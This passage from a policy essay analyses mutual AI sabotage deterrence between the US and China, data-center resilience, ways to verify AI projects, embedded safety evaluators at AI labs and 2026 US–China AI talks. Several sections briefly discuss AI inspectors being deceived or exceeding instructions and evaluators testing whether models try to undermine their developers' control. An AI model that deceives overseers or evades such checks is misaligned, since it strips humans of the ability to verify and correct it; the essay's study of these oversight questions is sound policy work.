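If both sides leave their data centers exposed, a successful surprise attack could give the attacker a large advantage. Suppose two states have 100 units of compute each. An attack that destroys 90% of the victim's compute leaves the attacker with ten times as much as the victim. If the victim's data centers are resilient enough that it loses only 30%, the attacker has 100 units to the victim's 70, which is hardly worth the risk of war. In a crisis, each exposed state would know that the other could gain the larger advantage by striking first.

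A defender of MAIM could reply that the victim would still be able to retaliate. Unlike a surprise attack on the bomber bases of the 1950s, an attack on a country's data centers leaves its missiles and hackers in place. The victim could wreck the attacker's data centers in return, and neither side would keep an advantage. This is a good reply as long as retaliation depends on people and missiles. But it weakens as governments come to depend on AI agents for cyberattacks and network defense, because those agents run in data centers, so an attack on the data centers would also reduce the victim's ability to retaliate.

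The reply also fails if, as in Mueller's chess comparison, a trailing state would gladly trade its own AI industry for the leader's.

It may not be possible to keep a large AI industry exposed. Mueller observes that the American industry is very large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned. These companies buy backup capacity for commercial reasons, and their customers demand it. To keep data centers exposed, the US government would have to forbid some of the precautions that let Amazon's customers recover after the strikes in the Gulf.

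Leaving data centers exposed is becoming riskier for society as well. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operation of American critical infrastructure, and that it is being adopted faster than safeguards are being put in place. If a water company or a power grid relies on models in a large data center, an attack on that data center could also disrupt the service. A government could keep such services running through backups elsewhere while leaving a frontier training site unfortified. This would preserve much of what MAIM's proponents want, but the government could also use the backup chips for research in an emergency.

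### Protecting nuclear forces and society

Protecting nuclear forces is the kind of resilience most likely to stop a government from acting out of desperation. Fearon's argument that AGI could not disarm a nuclear power applies only to a state that deploys its forces well, so he recommends investing in secure control systems and duplicate communications even with today's technology. He would apply the same principles to conventional missile forces, such as the American ones in the western Pacific that China could already attack.

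These changes may come too slowly. The US Navy began building the first of its Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020 and is due to finish it in 2031, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that the class should serve until late in the century. OpenAI has described a hypothetical scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Ten years at that pace would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned submarines had made its first deployment. AI could also help submarines hide, but a government that didn't want to rely on any one kind of weapon would have to start diversifying well before it saw the breakthrough it feared.

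Fearon adds that AI-enabled hacking could make leaders on both sides more cautious. Commanders who cannot tell whether an enemy has penetrated their systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, including a surprise attack. This would mildly favor peace, but only if both sides were about equally uncertain. A state that could clean its own networks while disabling its rival's would have a large, though perhaps temporary, advantage.

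A more resilient society might also find it easier to accept coming second in AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country's long-term gains from AI depend on what remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson thinks a country that reaches advanced AI second could still overtake the first by managing these harms better.

Suppose the first country gains 10 a year from advanced AI but loses 6 of it to such harms, for a net gain of 4. A second country starts three years later and also gains 10 a year, but loses only 2. It catches up six years after the first one started, when each has a net gain of 24, and is ahead from then on. A government that believed this would have a good reason not to attack the leader, but only if it also believed that the leader would spend those six years building its economy and leave its rivals alone.

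## How could inspections show that a project is not a bid for dominance?

A government that feared a rival's AI project could leave it alone if it had good evidence that the project was ordinary work. It would need to know where the rival keeps its advanced chips, whether those chips are training new models or running finished ones, whether AI systems are doing the research by themselves, and whether the rival has undisclosed data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give governments the leverage to demand this information rather than rely on spies alone.

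The United States and China have no public agreement to inspect each other's data centers. Most proposed inspection methods come from nuclear arms control or from security features that companies already use.

### Where are the chips?

Inspections would probably start from declarations. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. National law would require AI labs, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A jointly run technical office would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for a visit if it found a discrepancy. The agreement would give each country some warning of what the other was doing, but would not stop either from building larger models.

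Declarations need little new technology, so governments could start making them as soon as they agreed to. A state can lie in a declaration, but declarations are useful mainly because they give inspectors specific claims to check. For example, if a state declares that a building holds 80,000 chips, one visit could disprove it.

A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. A chip that replies over optical fiber within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometers away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. Hendrycks and colleagues say that timing replies to servers at several known locations would place a chip within tens to hundreds of kilometers, enough to identify the country in most cases. They think firmware updates could add this feature to chips such as Nvidia's H100, which already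 has related security functions.

The check would fail if someone copied a chip's secret identity to another machine and used that machine to respond. It also does not show what the chip is computing. China's own chips would need an equivalent feature, and the US government would have to trust it.

Guards and cameras at data center gates are closer to being ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of possible methods, rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center as highly feasible and achievable in under two years. Most large sites already have fences and cameras, so the main change would be to share control of them. The model is a Cold War arrangement in which, from 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked the large vehicles leaving it, while Soviet inspectors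 did the same at a plant in Utah.

Inspectors could also install their own cameras, pointed only at the chips, to show that nobody was adding, removing or modifying any. The IAEA already supplements its visits to nuclear sites with round-the-clock surveillance, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, points out. A camera can break down or lose its view, and inspectors then have to decide whether that was an accident. It helps to combine methods that fail for different reasons. If a location check and a camera each had a 30% chance of missing chips that someone had moved, and their failures were independent, both would miss them only 9% of the time.

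### Are there sites nobody has declared?

Inspecting declared sites cannot rule out secret ones. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. The claim is reasonable for the largest campuses, which need substations, cooling equipment and years of construction, and governments already have the satellites. It is less convincing for a smaller site in an old factory with its own power supply and a plausible industrial reason to give off heat.

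Inspectors can use chip inventories to work out how large a hidden site could be. Suppose a country owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s and inspectors could account for 98% of them. The missing 40,000 would be about half of what Huawei's Horinger site contains. They would need perhaps 60 megawatts, and a large aluminum smelter uses several times that. They would also amount to less than 3% of the computing power at Colossus 2 in Memphis, so a country could not easily win the race with them in 2026. The danger would grow as better software reduced the number of chips needed.

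A country could also hide chips abroad. Daley notes that a real agreement would need help from other countries that host relevant chips and cloud services. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates would then have to open their data centers to inspectors from one superpower while depending on investment from the other.

### Training or ordinary service?

Once inspectors have located the chips, they have to find out what the chips are doing. One clue is power use, which can be measured from outside the building. Customer demand tends to rise and fall with the working day, whereas a training run can keep its chips busy for weeks. The draft treaty also suggests watching heat and network traffic.

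These clues are rough. A site that draws 100 megawatts could contain either old chips or new ones that do three times as much computation per watt, so an observer who knew only its power use could misjudge its computation by a factor of three. The 2025 catalogue makes the same point about sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones. An operator could also disguise a training run by using batteries or unnecessary work to change the pattern of power demand.

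A stronger method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, which would severely slow ordinary training but hardly affect a chatbot. In training, many groups of chips typically process different data and then combine the resulting changes to the model. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, one full set of changes takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it over a link capped at 1 gigabyte per second would take about 33 minutes, and a training run may need many thousands of such exchanges. A chatbot's 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so the same link could carry more than 160,000 answers a second.

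The draft treaty includes limits of this kind and assigns an international body to develop better monitoring technology, since the tools are unfinished. Developers could weaken the limit by compressing the changes or exchanging them less often. If they cut the data a hundredfold, the 33 minutes would become 20 seconds.

Chips could also produce cryptographic records of their work, which could in principle confirm that a computation stayed within agreed limits without disclosing the model or its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues add that firmware could restrict chips to certain uses, such as running finished models, unless the owner obtained permission for others. Both methods require hardware that can withstand tampering by its owner, in this case a government with large laboratories and months of unsupervised access to the chips.

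None of these measures would reveal an intelligence recursion, because AI agents doing research are also finished models. A bandwidth cap would not stop them, and a record of their work could look much like that of a busy customer service.

### Is AI doing the research by itself?

Detecting an intelligence recursion requires inspecting the work itself. On-site inspectors could interview researchers, read the instructions given to AI agents, and check whether people review new model designs or merely sign off on them. They could also measure how quickly the lab's models are improving. Governments have long placed inspectors in banks, power stations and weapons plants, but have rarely asked them to judge whether a research group still controls its own research. A lab could also mislead inspectors by keeping its real work in another building or coaching its staff before each visit.

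Human inspectors also remember what they see, and an expert who can recognize a recursion can recognize a valuable new training method too. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest that AI systems do the inspections. An AI inspector would examine code and commands inside the facility and send out a short report, or only a verdict on whether the facility was complying.

An inspector that could send only yes-or-no verdicts would leak very little, however much it had read. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so one a day for a year would come to at most 365 bits, about as much as 45 characters of plain text.

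Building an inspector that both governments trusted would be hard. The host would want proof that the inspector could not secretly send out more information than agreed, and the rival would want proof that the host had not shown the inspector a staged version of the project or manipulated it into approving the real one. After the break-in at Hugging Face, both would also worry about an inspector that exceeded its instructions. If it damaged a training run by mistake, the host would have good reason to call that sabotage.

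A verdict given without supporting evidence is also hard to check. If AI inspectors gave one verdict a day at each of 50 sites and wrongly reported a violation once in a thousand times, there would be about 18 false accusations a year. The accusing government would have nothing to show, and the host would deny the violation. An AI verdict should therefore lead to a second check, perhaps by people with limited access, before anyone treats it as a finding.

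In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues called the idea of using an AI as the inspector "speculative but increasingly plausible". AI has since become much better at reading code, which helps with the inspection itself. Two hostile governments would still have to agree on who builds the inspector, who may test it and what machine it runs on. Better models will not solve these problems, which are as much political as technical.

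### Inspectors can also find targets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the transparency it requires can threaten a country's security. Each side needs to see enough to judge whether the other is complying, but as Daley puts their argument, the same access can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. A deal is possible only when inspections can provide enough assurance without revealing too much.

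Suppose two governments are considering four levels of access, with these invented odds:

| Access | Chance of missing a bid for dominance | Chance that a later attack would succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 40% |
| Cameras at the gates | 40% | 45% |
| Chip records and workload logs | 20% | 60% |
| Inspectors throughout the building | 5% | 85% |

If the worried government can tolerate a 25% chance of missing a bid for dominance, and the host can tolerate a 65% chance that an attack would succeed, both can accept inspection of records and logs. If the worried government will tolerate only a 10% chance of missing a bid, it will require full inspection, which the host will refuse even if it has nothing to hide.

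Mutual sabotage makes an inspection deal harder for both sides. A government that expects superintelligence to decide everything will tolerate very little risk of missing a bid for dominance. The host would be admitting inspectors from a country that has said it is ready to sabotage the project. The inspectors would need to examine some things that would also be useful to a saboteur, such as the power supply, the network and the people in charge. Missile inspections posed less of a problem because a country with missiles in hardened silos or submarines could reveal how many it had without making them much easier to destroy.

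American intelligence reportedly used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. In December 1998 the inspectors withdrew, and American and British bombing began within a day. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years. A Chinese official could cite this history as a reason not to admit American inspectors to a data center.

MAIM's proponents expect the threat of sabotage to open data centers to inspection, but the same threat makes inspectors more dangerous to admit. A host is more likely to let them in if it believes that a clean inspection would protect it. If it expects sabotage anyway, it should keep them out.

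Limited inspection is meant to avoid this problem. Cameras can show the chips but not the cooling equipment. Inspectors from a third country can make the visits, or the host can cover equipment unrelated to the agreement. AI inspectors and cryptographic records would limit disclosure the most, since both are meant to give the rival an answer without revealing the information behind it. In the table's terms, they would lower the chance of missing a bid without raising the chance of a successful attack by nearly as much.

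Daley doubts that technology will remove the trade-off, because the problems make one another worse. Better AI makes it easier to spot violations in a set of logs, but also to work out secrets the logs were never supposed to reveal. A government might agree to share certain records in 2027 and discover in 2029 that its rival's newest models could infer a training method from them. If it then shared less, opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital could point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access as a condition of staying in.

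He also says that governments would find mutual warning attractive if neither side expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, a condition that MAIM may not meet. A state that expected its lead to last would have little reason to take part, because warning its rival would give up the advantage of surprise. Inspections are therefore hardest to arrange when one government thinks it is about to win, and easiest when neither is very frightened.

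### Three visits or seven

Inspections can remain in dispute after governments have agreed on almost everything else. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about inspections, among other things, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a technical expert.

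A rough calculation suggests that neither number of visits would have reliably caught secret testing. Suppose instruments recorded 100 suspicious tremors in a year and 10 of them were secret tests. Three randomly chosen visits would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. If better instruments reduced the suspicious tremors to 20, with the same 10 tests among them, three visits would have an 89% chance, so improving the instruments would have helped more than increasing the visits from three to seven.

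The treaty that the two countries signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where inspections were unnecessary. It left out underground tests, and both countries continued them for more than 25 years. An AI agreement could similarly limit enormous training runs, which outsiders might notice, but leave out automated research because checking it would be too intrusive. Such an agreement would still be worth having, but it would push a determined state toward automated research, the activity that worries its rivals most.

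The number of visits would matter for data centers too. A quota that was generous for ten large campuses would cover only a small share of several hundred smaller sites. If satellite images, power records and chip inventories first narrowed the list of suspected sites, a small quota could cover much more of it, and would give inspectors fewer chances to spy than a large one.

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a different precedent, the Open Skies Treaty, in which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected it as spying, and the treaty did not take effect until 2002. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together, and members flew more than 1,500 missions over the next two decades. The rules limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimeters,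 enough to tell a tank from a truck. All members, including those without spy satellites, could obtain the pictures.

Open Skies shows that former enemies can make intrusive observation routine, with agreed limits on what each may see. But the United States withdrew in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted some flights and appeared to be using the pictures to plan strikes on American and European infrastructure. Russia left the following year. The complaint about infrastructure illustrates the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, even though the treaty revealed only what was visible from the air. What matters about an AI project happens indoors, so a flight over a data center would add little to the satellite pictures that both superpowers already have.

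### Evaluators inside American AI companies

The nearest thing to on-site AI inspection in 2026 has happened inside companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. They work in the company's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information.

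METR had already studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, the question most relevant to a recursion. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyzed the tests. AP (2026) led with the simpler statement that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, so a foreign government that read only the news would have missed how wide the range was.

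METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is encouraging evidence that a small team can find out something important about automated research in a few months. It also shows how openness trades off against confidentiality between companies, even without any threat of sabotage. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

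In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If evaluators with inside access and a cooperative company can disagree about whether models have crossed a threshold, two hostile governments would find it much harder to agree on whether a lab had started a recursion.

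OpenAI followed on November 16 with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Depending on the task, they may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to a company list quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

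OpenAI limits outside assessors more tightly than Anthropic does. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, beginning in early December, in which OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In September, Sam Altman had promised access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

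Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks these conversations matter because they reveal what an evaluator has failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

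### Why Beijing could not rely on them

Chinese officials could learn something from these evaluations. METR's figure of about twice the earlier pace is more reliable than a rumor, and a company that lets critics in risks some embarrassment. But the evaluators test whether models misbehave and whether safeguards work. A project could pass every such test and still be a bid for dominance, since a state seeking a strategic monopoly would also want a model that obeyed it.

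The redactions also cover what a rival government would most want to know. Anthropic gives information about compute and training as an example of what it cannot share publicly. Transluce's agreement keeps internal models out of its published results, though a project intended to surprise the world would run on such models.

The evaluators' independence also matters. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company socially, has too few staff, and holds no power that Anthropic cannot take back. This is harsh on METR, which disclosed its staff's ties to AI companies and disagreed with Anthropic in public, but the point about power is stronger. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have vetoed a METR review under an earlier arrangement,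 although it did not use that right or redact anything. The terms have since improved, but only because Anthropic chose to improve them. Beijing would add that American companies had invited the evaluators in, and that the US government could overrule those companies during a crisis.

Voluntary evaluation also covers only the companies that volunteer, so it provides no evidence about a secret government project in either country. It can also be too slow. An 11-week study is still useful when research is moving at twice its old pace, because the lab makes only about 22 weeks' worth of old-pace progress in that time. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a recursion that makes research ten times faster. The lab would then make about two years' worth of old-pace progress during the same study, and the findings would be out of date when they appeared, so inspectors would have to check for a recursion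 continuously.

Finally, spies can get into a project through its inspectors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and described both incidents as near-misses. An organization that held the secrets of several leading labs, or of both superpowers, would attract far more capable attackers, so companies and governments would tell it less.

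Two governments could still use the arrangement by requiring each leading lab to admit a permanent team that includes experts acceptable to the other side. The team would report a few agreed facts, such as whether people still approve new model designs. The rival would learn little about how the models work. The reports would be much more useful to it if they were independent of the lab and matched satellite and chip inventory data, because that could reduce the false alarms that would otherwise outnumber real ones.

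A rival might learn the most from such a team when the host state expelled it. A state that wanted to start a secret recursion at an inspected lab would have to deceive the inspectors or expel them, and expelling them would give its rival time to react. But governments also expel foreigners over trade disputes and spying scandals, so a rival that treated every expulsion as the start of a bid for dominance would only be guessing. The two governments would need a quick way to ask each other what had happened.

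## What can hotlines, notifications and promises of restraint do?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel involves no inspections. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces secrecy and misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities.

Communication channels work best for correcting mistaken beliefs about events. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network by accident, both governments benefit when Beijing quickly learns that it was unintended. Talking does much less to change beliefs about a rival's aims, because a state would deny planning a bid for dominance whether or not it was planning one.

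### When does a promise reassure a rival?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that states can reassure suspicious rivals through costly signals, actions that a peaceful state would be willing to take but an aggressive one would probably avoid. The signal has to be large enough that an aggressor would not send it as a trick, yet small enough that a peaceful state could survive if its rival took advantage.

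Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those forces.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is planning a bid for dominance. If the rival makes a promise that any state would make, the estimate stays at 20%. If it instead makes a promise that 90% of ordinary states would make but only 20% of states planning a bid would, the estimate falls to about 5%. But if the rival refuses to make this second promise, the estimate rises to about 67%. A proposal that the rival turns down can therefore leave both states worse off.

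Fearon distinguished in a 1997 article between signals that disadvantage the sender immediately, such as withdrawing tanks, and promises that do so only if a leader later breaks them. A leader loses nothing by breaking a promise if nobody can detect the breach, and this is the main weakness of most promises about AI.

### Promises that AI powers could make

Giving advance notice of large training runs would be a small burden for an ordinary developer, which will want to sell the model anyway. A state hoping to surprise its rivals would have to give up the surprise or stay silent and risk discovery. In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, 35 countries adopted a similar rule for armies, promising 21 days' notice of maneuvers in Europe by more than 25,000 troops. A training run inside an existing data center is much easier to hide than an army that size, and an intelligence recursion might begin without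 a large training run. Notice could prevent a false alarm over a sudden jump in power use at a known site, but it would not reveal much about a state determined to hide its work.

Incident reports can be more informative than denials because they embarrass the sender. Suppose a government finds foreign AI agents in its network and thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival government sent them deliberately rather than by accident. If the rival would volunteer an explanation within a day after half of genuine accidents but after only 5% of deliberate attacks, a prompt report would lower the estimate to about 6%. A denial after the victim complained would hardly change the estimate, because a guilty government would also deny responsibility. But governments can report only what their companies have noticed, and the reports would stop being useful if saboteurs learned to pass off their attacks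 as accidents.

Keeping a pledge not to automate AI research past a certain point would be a major sacrifice for a state planning a recursion. But such a state could easily make the pledge anyway, and outsiders could hardly check whether it kept its word. A government could make cheating riskier by writing the limit into law and rewarding employees who report violations. If 1,000 employees knew about a violation and each had an independent 0.2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 86%. With 50 employees, it would be about 10%. But a lab that has automated its research needs few people. Washington would also doubt that Chinese employees could safely report their own government.

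A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence faces the commitment problem because a state with a strategic monopoly could keep everything. Promising future payments would not improve the trailing state's chance of winning a later war. Handing over advanced chips or a copy of a leading model might improve it, and the leader could not easily take them back. This would be a costly signal in Kydd's sense, but it would also shrink the leader's advantage. In November 2026 Washington was doing the opposite. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries, three days before Trump and Xi met.

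The United States and China could also promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems. A state planning to disarm its rival would sign anyway and hide its intrusions, so signing would reveal little about a state's aims. The promise could still prevent accidents, because governments that meant it would order their hackers to stay out of those systems. If one side later found the other's code in its command network, neither could treat it as normal spying.

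India and Pakistan made a similar agreement in 1988, promising not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, despite several crises. The agreement includes no inspections. Washington and Beijing would find it harder to list their command systems, some of which also serve conventional forces, but each could start with the few it most wanted the other to avoid.

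Mazarr sees his proposed pledge not to attack a rival's AI progress as a base for further measures. He also suggests that the United States show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities, so that others don't expect it to subjugate them. By Kydd's test, such restraint is more convincing than a pledge, because a state seeking dominance would be reluctant to leave a real advantage unused. But rivals would see this restraint only after the United States had gained the advantage, which may be too late to prevent an attack.

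### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to set up a direct link, which opened that August, as the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV recounts in an October 2026 program on AI diplomacy.

The "red telephone" was a pair of teleprinter terminals connected by cable, with a radio link as backup. Each side wrote in its own language. Written messages left a record and gave translators and leaders time to think. Each government had to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators sent regular test messages.

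American and Soviet leaders first used their hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading toward the area were only going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved American warships toward Syria.

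In 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, a claim Carter publicly called false. Leaders can use a hotline to threaten and lie as easily as to explain themselves. Nobody can show that the hotline prevented a war, but Johnson's message about the aircraft shows how it could.

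### The 1972 naval agreement

American and Soviet warships often followed each other at dangerously close range in the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep their distance, signal their intentions and avoid disrupting the other side's formations. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, and each side had to give several days' notice of activities that would endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, mostly out of public view.

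The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union a quiet success in a 1985 article. Serious incidents had exceeded 100 a year in the late 1960s and became much less common after the agreement. The two navies also mostly followed the rules in October 1973, when their large fleets faced each other in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war. The agreement was not the only cause, since relations between the two countries were also improving. It also did not stop deliberate confrontation. In 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

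The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015, but these have been less successful. In October 2023 the Pentagon said Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American planes in two years, more than in the previous decade. China objects to American surveillance flights near its coast regardless of how the pilots behave, so it has less interest in making them safe.

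### How far does the Cold War comparison hold?

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the new US–China arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not slow AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no enforcement or verification. She thinks the Cold War offers some insight into their prospects, but that both the rivalry and the technology bring new challenges and opportunities.

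The comparison holds where both countries fear the same accident. Lonergan notes that they agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could worsen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. But both countries also see AI as central to their wider competition, and Beijing worries about its effects on Communist Party rule as well as on international security. The two governments might therefore disagree about what counts as an incident. For example, an American chatbot that spread criticism of the Party might alarm Beijing but not Washington.

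AI incidents are also harder to notice than naval ones. Two captains know at once that their ships have nearly collided, whereas an AI company may not discover for weeks what its agents have done. Navies can order their captains to follow an agreement, but most of the AI agents involved belong to private companies.

### US–China talks in 2026

The United States and China first agreed to hold AI talks in 2023 and met in Geneva in May 2024. According to CCTV, Trump and Xi revived the idea when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

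In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue that would let each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

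Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi said the two countries should develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Trump said AI concerned humanity's future and that they should keep talking and cooperate more.

Both governments then published lists of what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The American list describes the same dialogue and channel in slightly different words, and the two governments' later accounts differ more:

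| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| November summit | Humans must be involved in major military actions | AI must always remain under human control |
| Global rules | Trump opposes them | The United Nations should take the lead |

The difference in names is mostly cosmetic. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to the term "super intelligence"; China's list does not use it. Trump ordered the US government on September 29 to use the term for all AI, so it does not mean that the channel is reserved for AI vastly better than humans.

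The disagreement between China and the United States over global rules matters more. On September 28 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

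It is not clear whether the incident channel is operating yet. CCTV quoted Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, as saying he understood that it was. But on November 10 Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

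Trust was limited as the Shenzhen meeting approached. On November 16, the day of the new chip restrictions, reporters asked China's Foreign Ministry about an AI declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to dividing the field by ideology or forming exclusive blocs, the Chinese outlet Jiemian reported.

Trump and Xi met on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be allowed to launch major military operations without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's more general call to keep AI under human control, but mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel. The Chinese account does not contradict Bessent's, but it does not confirm the more specific promise.

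There is no clear public evidence that the exchange due by November took place as a separate session. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so either government could count the presidents' conversation there as that exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

At a meeting in China on November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin also announced agreements on nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Including Russia matters because it is not part of the US–China channel.

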